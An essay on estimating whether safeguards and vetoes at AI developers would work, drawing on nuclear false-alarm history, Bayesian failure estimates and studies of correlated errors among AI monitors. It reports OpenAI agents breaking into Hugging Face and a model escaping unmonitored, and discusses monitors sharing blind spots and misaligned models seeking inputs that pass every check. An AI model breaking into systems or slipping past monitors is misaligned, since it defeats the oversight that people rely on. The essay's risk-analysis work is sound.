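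The OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest formal veto in the table. The board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the chief executive, Sam Altman, left in 2024 when it became independent. But according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs this committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee hears about a launch from the people proposing it. OpenAI's legal framework for Europe gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" and refers readers back to the same appendix for details of who decides on deployment.

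Anthropic's board and its Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects directors, must approve a risk report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. The marginal risk argument is that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board to sign off on models above a certain capability, which implies that no such rule exists. According to the public change log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company gave the Trust more information in April 2026. The Trust now gets regular briefings, may request outside review of a risk report and approves the choice of reviewers.

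Both companies have also let more people know about problems. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have ordinary clearance, and OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". None of these people can stop a release, but they can object, resign or perhaps talk to a journalist, which makes them harder to ignore.

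A veto over a single action has to work much faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one introduced after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This rule should make staff more willing to stop a run, because they don't have to prove that it is dangerous. But a model still has up to an hour to act, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if the three teams disagree.

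### Vetoes bypassed, dropped and used

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, through which each company could, on paper, stop the other from deploying some models. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and that GPT-4 was the first model to qualify.

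A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gives a different account. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It is unclear how much Altman knew, since Microsoft reportedly had not told OpenAI's leadership. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports another dispute, in which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner asked for the records and found approval for only one.

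These accounts rest on interviews and internal documents that outsiders cannot check. If they are right, the joint board had authority over the test but could not exercise it because the test went ahead without the board. OpenAI's directors had authority over Altman but relied on chance conversations for information. They dismissed him in November 2023 over a broader loss of trust, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Even clear legal authority may not last long if the people subject to it would rather quit than obey.

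Anthropic weakened a veto openly. Until February 2026, it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0 dropped this language. Williams and Freund report two reasons for the change. The first is that less careful companies could take the lead if Anthropic stopped while others carried on. The second is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive response. In the inequality, competition raises C, the cost of stopping, and lowers H, because a rival may do the same harm anyway.

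Anthropic's old commitment to pause was weaker than many readers thought, because it always had an escape clause. The clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic later broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still expect replacing the old commitment to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a bigger scandal than publishing a report that admits the risk and justifies going ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification should barely change a forecast.

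Yet in April 2026, about six weeks after dropping the commitment, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own systems. Version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, so Anthropic seems to have withheld the model by choice. The decision cost it sales to the general public, but the selected organisations could still use the model, and Anthropic later released its successor in two forms with different safeguards. The case is therefore evidence that Anthropic is willing to delay and restrict a model, but not that it would give one up.

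A more expensive test came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model. Johnson reports a delay of six weeks, which Amodei may extend if progress by January is unsatisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would like new legislation to let a federal centre decide when developers must pause. A pause that also bound rivals would cost each company less, so this proposal fits the reasons Anthropic gave in February.

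OpenAI made similar sacrifices in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also said that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for releasing the model.

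This is decent evidence that OpenAI will accept weeks of delay for a model it still intends to release. It is much less encouraging about whether the company would know when to intervene. The August measures came after the break-in at Hugging Face, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Without that monitoring, nobody at OpenAI could have known to stop it.

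It is also unclear whose veto it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the company has not said who made the August decision. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denies that. A safety official may have forced the issue, or the whole leadership may have agreed at once. A forecaster would like to know which, because a decision by management to hold back differs from someone else overruling management. In all the AI cases here where a developer held something back, the company announced its own decision. None is known to involve a board or an advisory group blocking a launch that the chief executive wanted, so these cases show very little about what would happen if one tried.

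### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

The argument from nuclear history to AI goes roughly like this:

1. Nuclear organisations had strong reasons to prevent an unintended detonation or launch, yet their safeguards were often weaker than officials claimed.
2. This happened because of pressure to keep weapons ready, secrecy, and overseers' dependence on the people they oversaw.
3. AI developers work under similar pressures.
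4. So a forecaster who lacks evidence to the contrary should expect AI safeguards and vetoes to be weaker than developers claim.

The records on Goldsboro and the Minuteman support the opening premise well, though they come from cases that went wrong. The premise about causes is weaker, because the Air Force's motives for leaving the codes with the crews are poorly documented. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives some support for blaming secrecy. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and one of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

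Most objections concern the claim that AI developers are in a similar position. Perhaps the best is that strangers attack AI safeguards every day, whereas nobody could repeatedly crash bombers to test a hydrogen bomb's safety switch. That is a reason to put more trust in the classifiers on a public product, but not in the safeguards on internal models. Daily attacks also don't test the people who hold vetoes. Missile crews get more practice of this kind, because they rehearse emergencies every month, while OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards.

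Developers also compete for customers, which the Air Force did not. The analogy fails here, but the difference mostly strengthens the conclusion, because competition discourages the use of a veto. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it admits this publicly and remains more protective than the rival. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging faster deployment. Amodei argues that competition can also encourage responsibility, because recruits and customers reward a responsible company and rivals then copy it. Both effects probably exist, but Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment suggest the pressure to keep up is considerable.

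Copying is a bigger problem for the comparison with nuclear weapons, because once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, its developer can no longer stop other people from running it. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who say this has no direct nuclear parallel. Ord, another author in the review, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even very strict security would leave rival AI teams close behind. A successful veto at one company may therefore only delay the event. In another respect, nuclear history is too pessimistic a guide, because a developer that has kept control of the weights can withdraw a model the day after releasing it, while nobody can recall a missile.

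No state runs these systems, so no commander outside the company has the final say on a veto. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Andrew Jones (2025) is persuaded by arguments that nuclear governance will not work for AI, because AI lacks state control and reliable means of verification and is harder to contain. The lack of state control also means less secrecy. OpenAI published its concern about Astra within a day, while the public learned about the Minuteman codes decades late. Hidden weaknesses at AI developers may come out sooner, at least when a company or its employees want to talk.

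Hatz defends the nuclear comparison despite such differences. Scholars mostly use it to borrow concepts, to learn what failed, or to make ambitious policies thinkable, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be very alike. This reasonably supports asking about authority, information and willingness separately. But the count of 43 works doesn't show how widely scholars support the analogy, because Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from it. Applying a failure rate from one field to the other would require close similarity, and none of the three uses involves doing that. Forecasters can therefore treat nuclear history as a reason to give an untested veto a lower chance of working, but they can't use it to decide how much lower.

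## Putting a number on safeguards no outsider has seen

A forecaster who still needs a number has to estimate it from public information. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) does this for one route to catastrophe, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launches missiles in response. The paper estimates the annual probability of such a launch. Its estimate excludes deliberate first strikes, unauthorised launches and accidents like the one at Goldsboro.

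Barrett and colleagues were in much the same position as someone forecasting an AI accident today. Both governments keep their launch procedures secret, and some of the vagueness may be deliberate, to complicate an enemy's planning. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, stopped releasing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s. Nobody has launched on a false alarm, so there was no failure rate to look up. Barrett and colleagues had to work from unclassified studies, seven years of old alarm counts and many assumptions.

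### From alarm to launch

NORAD deals with a possible attack in three stages.

| Stage | What sets it off | False alarms that outsiders know of |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One type of sensor, such as a satellite, reports a possible attack | 43 to 255 a year in the US from 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | Another type of sensor, usually radar, seems to confirm it | Two a year in three of those years, none in the other four |
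| Missile Attack Conference | NORAD is highly confident and briefs the president | None in the US, one equivalent in Russia |

The seven annual counts total 999 alarms at the lowest stage and six at the middle one, so about one alarm in 170 went further. In the Russian case, in 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues place Petrov's 1983 alarm at the middle stage.

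In a crisis the stages give less protection. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about whether an attack was likely, and any two of them were enough for high confidence. High tension already counts as the intelligence warning, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Barrett and colleagues therefore assume that during a crisis even an alarm at the lowest stage can reach the president if operators fail to explain it before time runs out.

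They assume that the time operators need to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Their central value for y is 3.5 minutes. Russian leaders might have 16 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, and only about 1% of false alarms would remain unexplained that long. They might have almost no time if the attack appeared to come from a submarine near the coast, so nearly every such alarm would still be unexplained when they had to decide.

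They put the yearly chance of a crisis at 0 to 6%, with 2% most likely because they counted the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in fifty years. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. Together, these estimates give an average of about 14 hours of crisis per year.

### The fault tree and the simulation

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, which are joined by an AND gate, and adds the rates of alternative routes, which are joined by an OR gate. In this tree, a mistaken launch happens in a calm period OR in a crisis. The calm branch requires a middle-stage alarm AND its promotion to the highest stage AND a decision to launch. The crisis branch has the same steps but can also start with an unexplained alarm from the lowest stage.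 Each branch also allows for a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like the start of an attack.

If alarms of type i arrive at random xᵢ times a year, and each leads to a launch only when conditions with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on all hold, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is

**x = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …**

This is the formula R ≈ λ × p × c, with λ split by type of alarm and the other terms split into steps.

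A second check adds protection only if it can catch what the first one missed, and drawing the tree can show when it can't. For example, a real act of sabotage goes unnoticed if either Anthropic's supervising model misses it or the model that filters the supervisor's alarms discards the alarm. Suppose the supervisor misses 9% of cases, as in Anthropic's pilot test, and the filter wrongly discards 9% of the real alarms it receives (an invented figure). About 17% of cases then go unnoticed.

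A rough estimate for the calm branch multiplies three numbers: the yearly rate of middle-stage alarms, the chance that an alarm is promoted, and the chance that a leader then launches. Six alarms in seven years is 0.86 a year, or about 1.7 for both countries if Russia's system behaves like the American one, as Barrett and colleagues assume. Their rule for safeguards that have never failed, which the next part derives, puts the two chances at about 1 in 65 and 1 in 3 on average. The result is about 0.009 launches a year.

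The full model has many more inputs, most of them very uncertain. Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range of possible values, had a computer draw 10,000 sets of inputs from those ranges, and calculated the annual risk for each set. They did this twice because analysts disagree about whether leaders would believe an alarm in a calm period.

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | If leaders might launch at any time | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
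|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The mean is more than twice the median because a minority of the draws gave very high risks. A forecaster who must state one probability should use the mean, since the high draws are real possibilities and the median doesn't reflect how high they are.

About half of the 2% comes from crises, which take up an average of 14 hours a year. That half is proportional to the chance that a leader who gets a top-level alarm in a crisis will launch, and there are no data on that chance. Barrett and colleagues assumed it was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so its average is 50%. If the right average were 5%, the risk from crises would drop from about 1% to 0.1%.

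### A safeguard that has never failed

Many safeguards against catastrophe have a perfect record because they have faced few or no serious tests. Barrett and colleagues use a standard Bayesian method to estimate the probability that such a safeguard will fail.

Let p be the unknown probability that the safeguard fails in one trial. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To turn this into a probability density, the forecaster divides it by its area between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The result is

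**f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, with mean 1/(n + 2)**

| Trials without a failure (n) | Mean failure probability | 95% chance that p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Barrett and colleagues set n at 1 for the chance that a leader launches in a calm period, because of the Norwegian rocket. For the chance that a middle-stage alarm is promoted to the highest stage, n is the number of middle-stage alarms since 1975. The rule requires that no such alarm has ever been promoted, yet they also count the Norwegian rocket as a false alarm that reached the highest stage. Counting it as one failure in n trials would make the mean 2/(n + 2), doubling the calm-period part of their estimate.

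The uniform prior is a substantial assumption, even though it sounds neutral. Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives a mean of 0.5/(n + 1) after n trials with no failures. That mean is 0.056 after 8 trials and 0.005 after 98, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 under the uniform prior. An engineer with good reason to start from an estimate of one in a thousand would barely change it after either record. With no trials, the answer comes entirely from the prior, so the 50% estimate for a launch in a crisis contains no information about leaders.

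The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the problem. A forecaster who knows nothing about a system and treats its failure as one step gets an average probability of 1/2. Splitting the failure into three independent unknown steps gives 1/8, and splitting it into ten gives about 1 in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues had no data on whether a nuclear terrorist attack would hit the United States or Russia, whether it would look like a missile attack, or whether the alarm would reach the highest stage, so they gave each a uniform distribution. They call some of these values "somewhat arbitrary". Using one uniform factor instead of three would have made the average four times as high, so their finding that terrorism matters much less than ordinary false alarms depends partly on this choice.

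A more practical difficulty is that the trials may not resemble the real event. Barrett and colleagues did not count the Norwegian rocket as evidence of what a leader would do in a crisis, because it came in a calm period. AI developers' tests raise the same problem. Suppose 98 testers each spend an afternoon trying to get past a classifier, and all of them fail. The rule gives a failure probability of 1%, but a determined group might spend months on it. If a forecaster thinks each afternoon counts as a tenth of a real attempt, n is 9.8 and the mean is about 8.5%. If the afternoons count for nothing, the mean returns to 50%.

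When Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms had been rarer than the old counts implied, the rule's estimate of the risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms. In a simplified calculation with one middle-stage alarm a year for 40 years and no promotions, the estimated chance that an alarm is promoted is 1/42, which gives 0.024 promotions a year. With half as many alarms, the chance is 1/22 and the rate is 0.023. The rate barely changes because each alarm that operators handle correctly is evidence that they are reliable, so fewer alarms mean less of that evidence.

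Preventing false alarms is still useful. If NORAD halved its alarms from tomorrow, the 40 past successes would still count, and the estimated rate would fall by half. The odd result applies only when the forecaster's beliefs about the past change. But it shows that a low number of reported alarms is ambiguous, at an AI developer as much as at NORAD, because the system may be safe or may rarely have been tested.

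### Why multiplying failure probabilities misleads

A forecaster who knows nothing about three safeguards might treat each one's failure probability as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which averages 1/2. If the three probabilities are independent, the chance that all three safeguards fail is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.

Now suppose one team built all three safeguards under the same time pressure, so that they share a single unknown failure probability p. For any given p, all three fail with probability p³, and the average of p³ between 0 and 1 is 1/4. Going through the safeguards in order gives the same answer. The first fails with probability 1/2. Its failure is evidence that the team does poor work, which raises the estimate for the next to 2/3, and a second failure raises it to 3/4 for the last. Multiplying 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 gives 1/4. The ratio between the estimates for shared and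 separate unknowns grows quickly with more safeguards. With ten, the probability that all fail is 1 in 11 if they share one unknown failure probability, compared with 1 in 1,024 if each has its own.

The safeguards in this example are linked only because the forecaster doesn't know something they have in common, not because one affects another. Barrett and colleagues treat most of their inputs as unrelated, so their mean is too low if whatever makes officers quick to promote a false alarm also makes leaders quick to launch.

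One event can also disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. Components are prone to it when they share a design, supplier, maintenance crew or location. It is a major concern at nuclear power plants, and according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a greater potential for common-cause failure often makes a deficiency substantially more serious.

The simplest way to calculate it is the beta-factor model. Each safeguard fails with probability p, and a fraction β (beta) of those failures come from a cause that defeats all of them. Two safeguards then both fail with probability

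**βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.000081. The total is about 11 times the 0.0001 we would get if all failures were independent. The table keeps p at 0.01 and varies β.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two safeguards fail | All of three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
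| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Adding a third safeguard makes the system a hundred times safer if the safeguards fail independently. If a tenth of failures are shared, it removes only about 7% of the risk, and the developer would do better to find the shared cause.

The nuclear industry can estimate β from decades of records, but no such records exist for AI safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it supports a β well above zero but can't be used to calculate its value.

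At least one shared cause of safeguard failure has already appeared. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, so the company's monitoring was not running on it. Misjudging what a model can do may weaken every safeguard whose strictness depends on the model's capability rating, including the deployment gate, the monitoring and the security around the weights.

The best way to handle a shared cause of failure is to give it its own branch in the tree, as Barrett and colleagues did with crises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer rates a model correctly 95% of the time, and two safeguards each fail 1% of the time in those cases. The other 5% of the time, the developer underrates the model, and each safeguard fails half the time. Each safeguard's average failure probability is 3.45%, and squaring that gives a 0.12% chance that both fail. Calculating the branches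 separately gives 1.26%, more than ten times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the cases where the developer underrated the model.

### When an extra safeguard makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra safeguard can be harmful, not just useless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make those facilities less secure.

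Adding safeguards can backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, in which an added safeguard creates a new way for the whole system to fail. For example, if one guard in a thousand would help a thief, the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1% in a force of ten and 5% in a force of fifty. The second is social shirking, in which each guard pays less attention because somebody else is watching. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take bigger risks.

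All three could happen at an AI developer. A monitoring model needs access to sensitive logs, so it is another potential insider threat if it has the same hidden flaw as the agent it watches. Staff may read alarms less carefully if they believe a model has already sorted them. A company that trusts its new monitor may also give its agents more freedom. If the monitor halves the failure probability but the company then allows twice as many dangerous events, the formula gives the same risk as before.

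How often extra safeguards backfire is a separate question. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that extra guards can backfire and adds other ways it can happen, such as damage to morale. But he argues that this only proves that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledges, and not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent but not how common it is. A forecaster should usually expect a new safeguard to help somewhat, but should be suspicious when a developer announces one together with a riskier use of its models.

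### AI models that check AI models

Developers increasingly use one AI model to watch another, so a forecaster needs to know how often two models make the same mistake. This is one of the few parts of the problem that outsiders can measure for themselves. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim as

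**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

where p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. When errors are rare and the two rates are similar, ρ plays nearly the same part as β.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on the same sets of claims, partly by asking the models and partly with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They call the benefit of mixing model families "largely illusory", though developers often hope that a checker from a different family will make different mistakes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

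That conclusion fits checkers that are often wrong, as these were, but it may be too pessimistic for good ones. If two checkers each miss 1% of cases, the same drop in correlation cuts the share of cases that both miss from 0.37% to 0.27%, which is a useful improvement. They would still miss the same case about 27 times as often as independent checkers.

Other researchers have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of all 15 did worse than the best single model. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar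 mistakes, even when they come from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be ones that other models also make.

Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were logically related. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, k judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2.

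The same formula applies when the forecasters are AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among people is 0.1 to 0.3. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, so their agreement about the risk of a catastrophe should add little confidence.

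The correlations between every pair of checkers don't determine how often all the checkers fail at once. Suppose checkers A and B each fail half the time, independently, and checker C fails whenever A and B both fail or both succeed. Any two of the three are then independent, but all three fail together 1/4 of the time instead of the 1/8 that full independence implies. If C instead fails only when A and B differ, all three never fail together. Chen (2026) proved the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and looked for the effect in 67 models. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the maths problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key could make all the models look wrong together.

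In the studies by Gorbett, Kohli and Chen, average correlations between models' errors, with each answer scored as right or wrong, ran from about 0.25 to 0.53. These figures come from unintentional mistakes on test questions. A real attacker would search for something that gets past every check, and so might a misaligned model, which makes joint failure more likely than the tests suggest. On the other hand, a monitor that sees an agent's whole record may have an easier task than a model answering a hard question. A forecaster who knows nothing else could reasonably start by assuming that between a quarter and a half of an AI checker's failures are shared with the next checker, though this range is a judgement.

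A developer could replace that judgement with a measurement by sending planted examples of sabotage through its whole chain of checks and counting how many get past all of them. The result would account for any correlation between the checks' failures, at least for the kinds of sabotage the developer had thought to plant.

### What a very wide range is good for

The main result in Barrett and colleagues is a range from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. That range includes both the optimist's estimate of the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, 1 in 5,000, and the pessimist's, 1 in 50, so it is reasonable to ask whether the exercise was worth doing.

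*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report by a National Academies expert committee, concludes that narrow questions may be more tractable than the overall risk and more useful to decision makers. Examples are whether a nuclear command system's communications work as intended, or how likely a border detector is to notice a given level of radiation. The report also concludes that comparing the risk under different options may be more useful than stating the absolute risk.

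Baum and Barrett, who both worked on the 2013 model, seem to have moved in the same direction. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) has better coverage than the 2013 model. It sets out 14 scenarios that might cover every route to nuclear war and collects 60 historical incidents, but it gives no probability because calculating one would take "considerable guesswork".

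The committee is right that narrow questions are easier. An outsider is much more likely to learn what share of a developer's internal agents run under monitoring than the chance of losing control of one. But to get the overall risk from narrow answers, someone still has to judge how the failures are linked and which routes to failure the questions leave out. The committee also notes that new information can increase uncertainty, for example by revealing a new way to fail, as happened when Anthropic discovered that its contractors had used its models without the biological-weapons classifiers.

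The 2013 model's comparisons are better than its absolute numbers. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall to a third, or to a tenth if leaders would launch only in a crisis. That range is far more precise than the estimate of the risk itself. Some of the other comparisons follow directly from an assumption. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping missiles off alert half the time would roughly halve the risk, but they had assumed that missiles off alert are never launched by mistake.

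A wide range can also settle a decision when both ends lead to the same choice. Suppose a mistaken launch would do $100 trillion of damage (an invented figure). A measure that halves the risk is worth $10 billion a year at the bottom of the range and $3.5 trillion a year at the top, so a government should buy it for $1 billion without waiting for a better estimate. If the measure cost $100 billion a year, the range would not settle the decision. Martin Hellman, who puts the risk of nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1% a year, similarly argued to the committee that even an estimate with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty can be relevant to policy.

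The range is also evidence against extreme confidence. Its bottom end is 1 in 5,000 a year, so someone who believes the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is below one in a million has to say which input is wrong and by how much. The range doesn't refute them, because some of its inputs are probably too high, though it also leaves out routes that would raise the risk.

Most of the uncertainty in the simulation came from the time leaders have to decide, the number of middle-stage alarms, the split between submarine and land-based missiles, and the chance that a leader would launch. NORAD could resolve the uncertainty about its own alarms by publishing its counts since 1983. But no archive contains the chance that a leader would launch in a crisis, so much of the uncertainty would remain even with complete openness.

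## Forecasts that state which safeguards are assumed

Someone who gives a single number for the risk of an AI catastrophe has usually assumed something about safeguards without writing it down. A conditional forecast makes the assumption explicit. The forecaster estimates the risk once supposing that a safeguard is in force and again supposing that it is not, then weights the two estimates by how likely each situation is:

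**R = w × R₁ + (1 − w) × R₀**

R₁ is the risk with the safeguard in force, R₀ is the risk without it, and w is the chance that the safeguard is in force (1 − q in the earlier notation).

The split lets different people estimate different parts of the forecast. A biologist can estimate R₀ and R₁ for a safeguard described in the question without knowing a developer's confidential information. Secrecy mostly makes w harder to estimate. The larger the difference between R₀ and R₁, the more w matters, so if they are close, the forecaster doesn't need to know that secret.

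### The 2025 biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that took this approach to biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

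The median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some other capabilities had a similar effect, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

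The institute tested mitigations in a separate scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% without the mitigations and 0.4% with them. The 0.4% comes from a different scenario than the 1.5%, though news reports tend to compare the two.

The 0.3% forecast is unconditional, so it should already include each expert's guess about how AI would develop. An expert who put the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall must have thought the capability at most 20% likely by the date in the question, and less likely if they saw any risk without it. The experts did think it unlikely, with the median respondent expecting AI to reach that score only after 2030.

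### Whose mitigations they are

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on two sets of measures. First, governments require the most capable AI models to have closed weights, which the developer doesn't publish, and companies add safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Second, major economies require companies that make custom DNA to screen customers and the sequences they order.

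A developer can strengthen its own model against jailbreaks and keep the weights closed, but it can't stop a rival from publishing weights or pass a screening law. The fall of 0.85 percentage points is therefore an estimate of what several industries and governments could achieve together, and a single developer should get credit for only part of it.

To see how the split could matter, suppose that each set of measures alone would remove the same share of the risk above the 0.3% baseline, and that the two sets work independently. Either set alone would then leave about 32% of the added risk, for an annual risk of about 0.61%. The even split is invented, and so are the chances in this table, which treat the two sets as unrelated.

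| Measures on AI models | DNA screening | Chance | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | 40% | 0.40% |
| In force | Not in force | 40% | 0.61% |
| Not in force | In force | 10% | 0.61% |
| Not in force | Not in force | 10% | 1.25% |

The weighted risk is 0.59%. It would fall to 0.50% if the forecaster learned for certain that the measures on AI models were in force, and to 0.44% if the forecaster learned the same about DNA screening. Screening has the larger effect here only because the forecaster was less sure of it. Still, someone who followed only developers' disclosures would miss the information about screening, which would change the estimate more.

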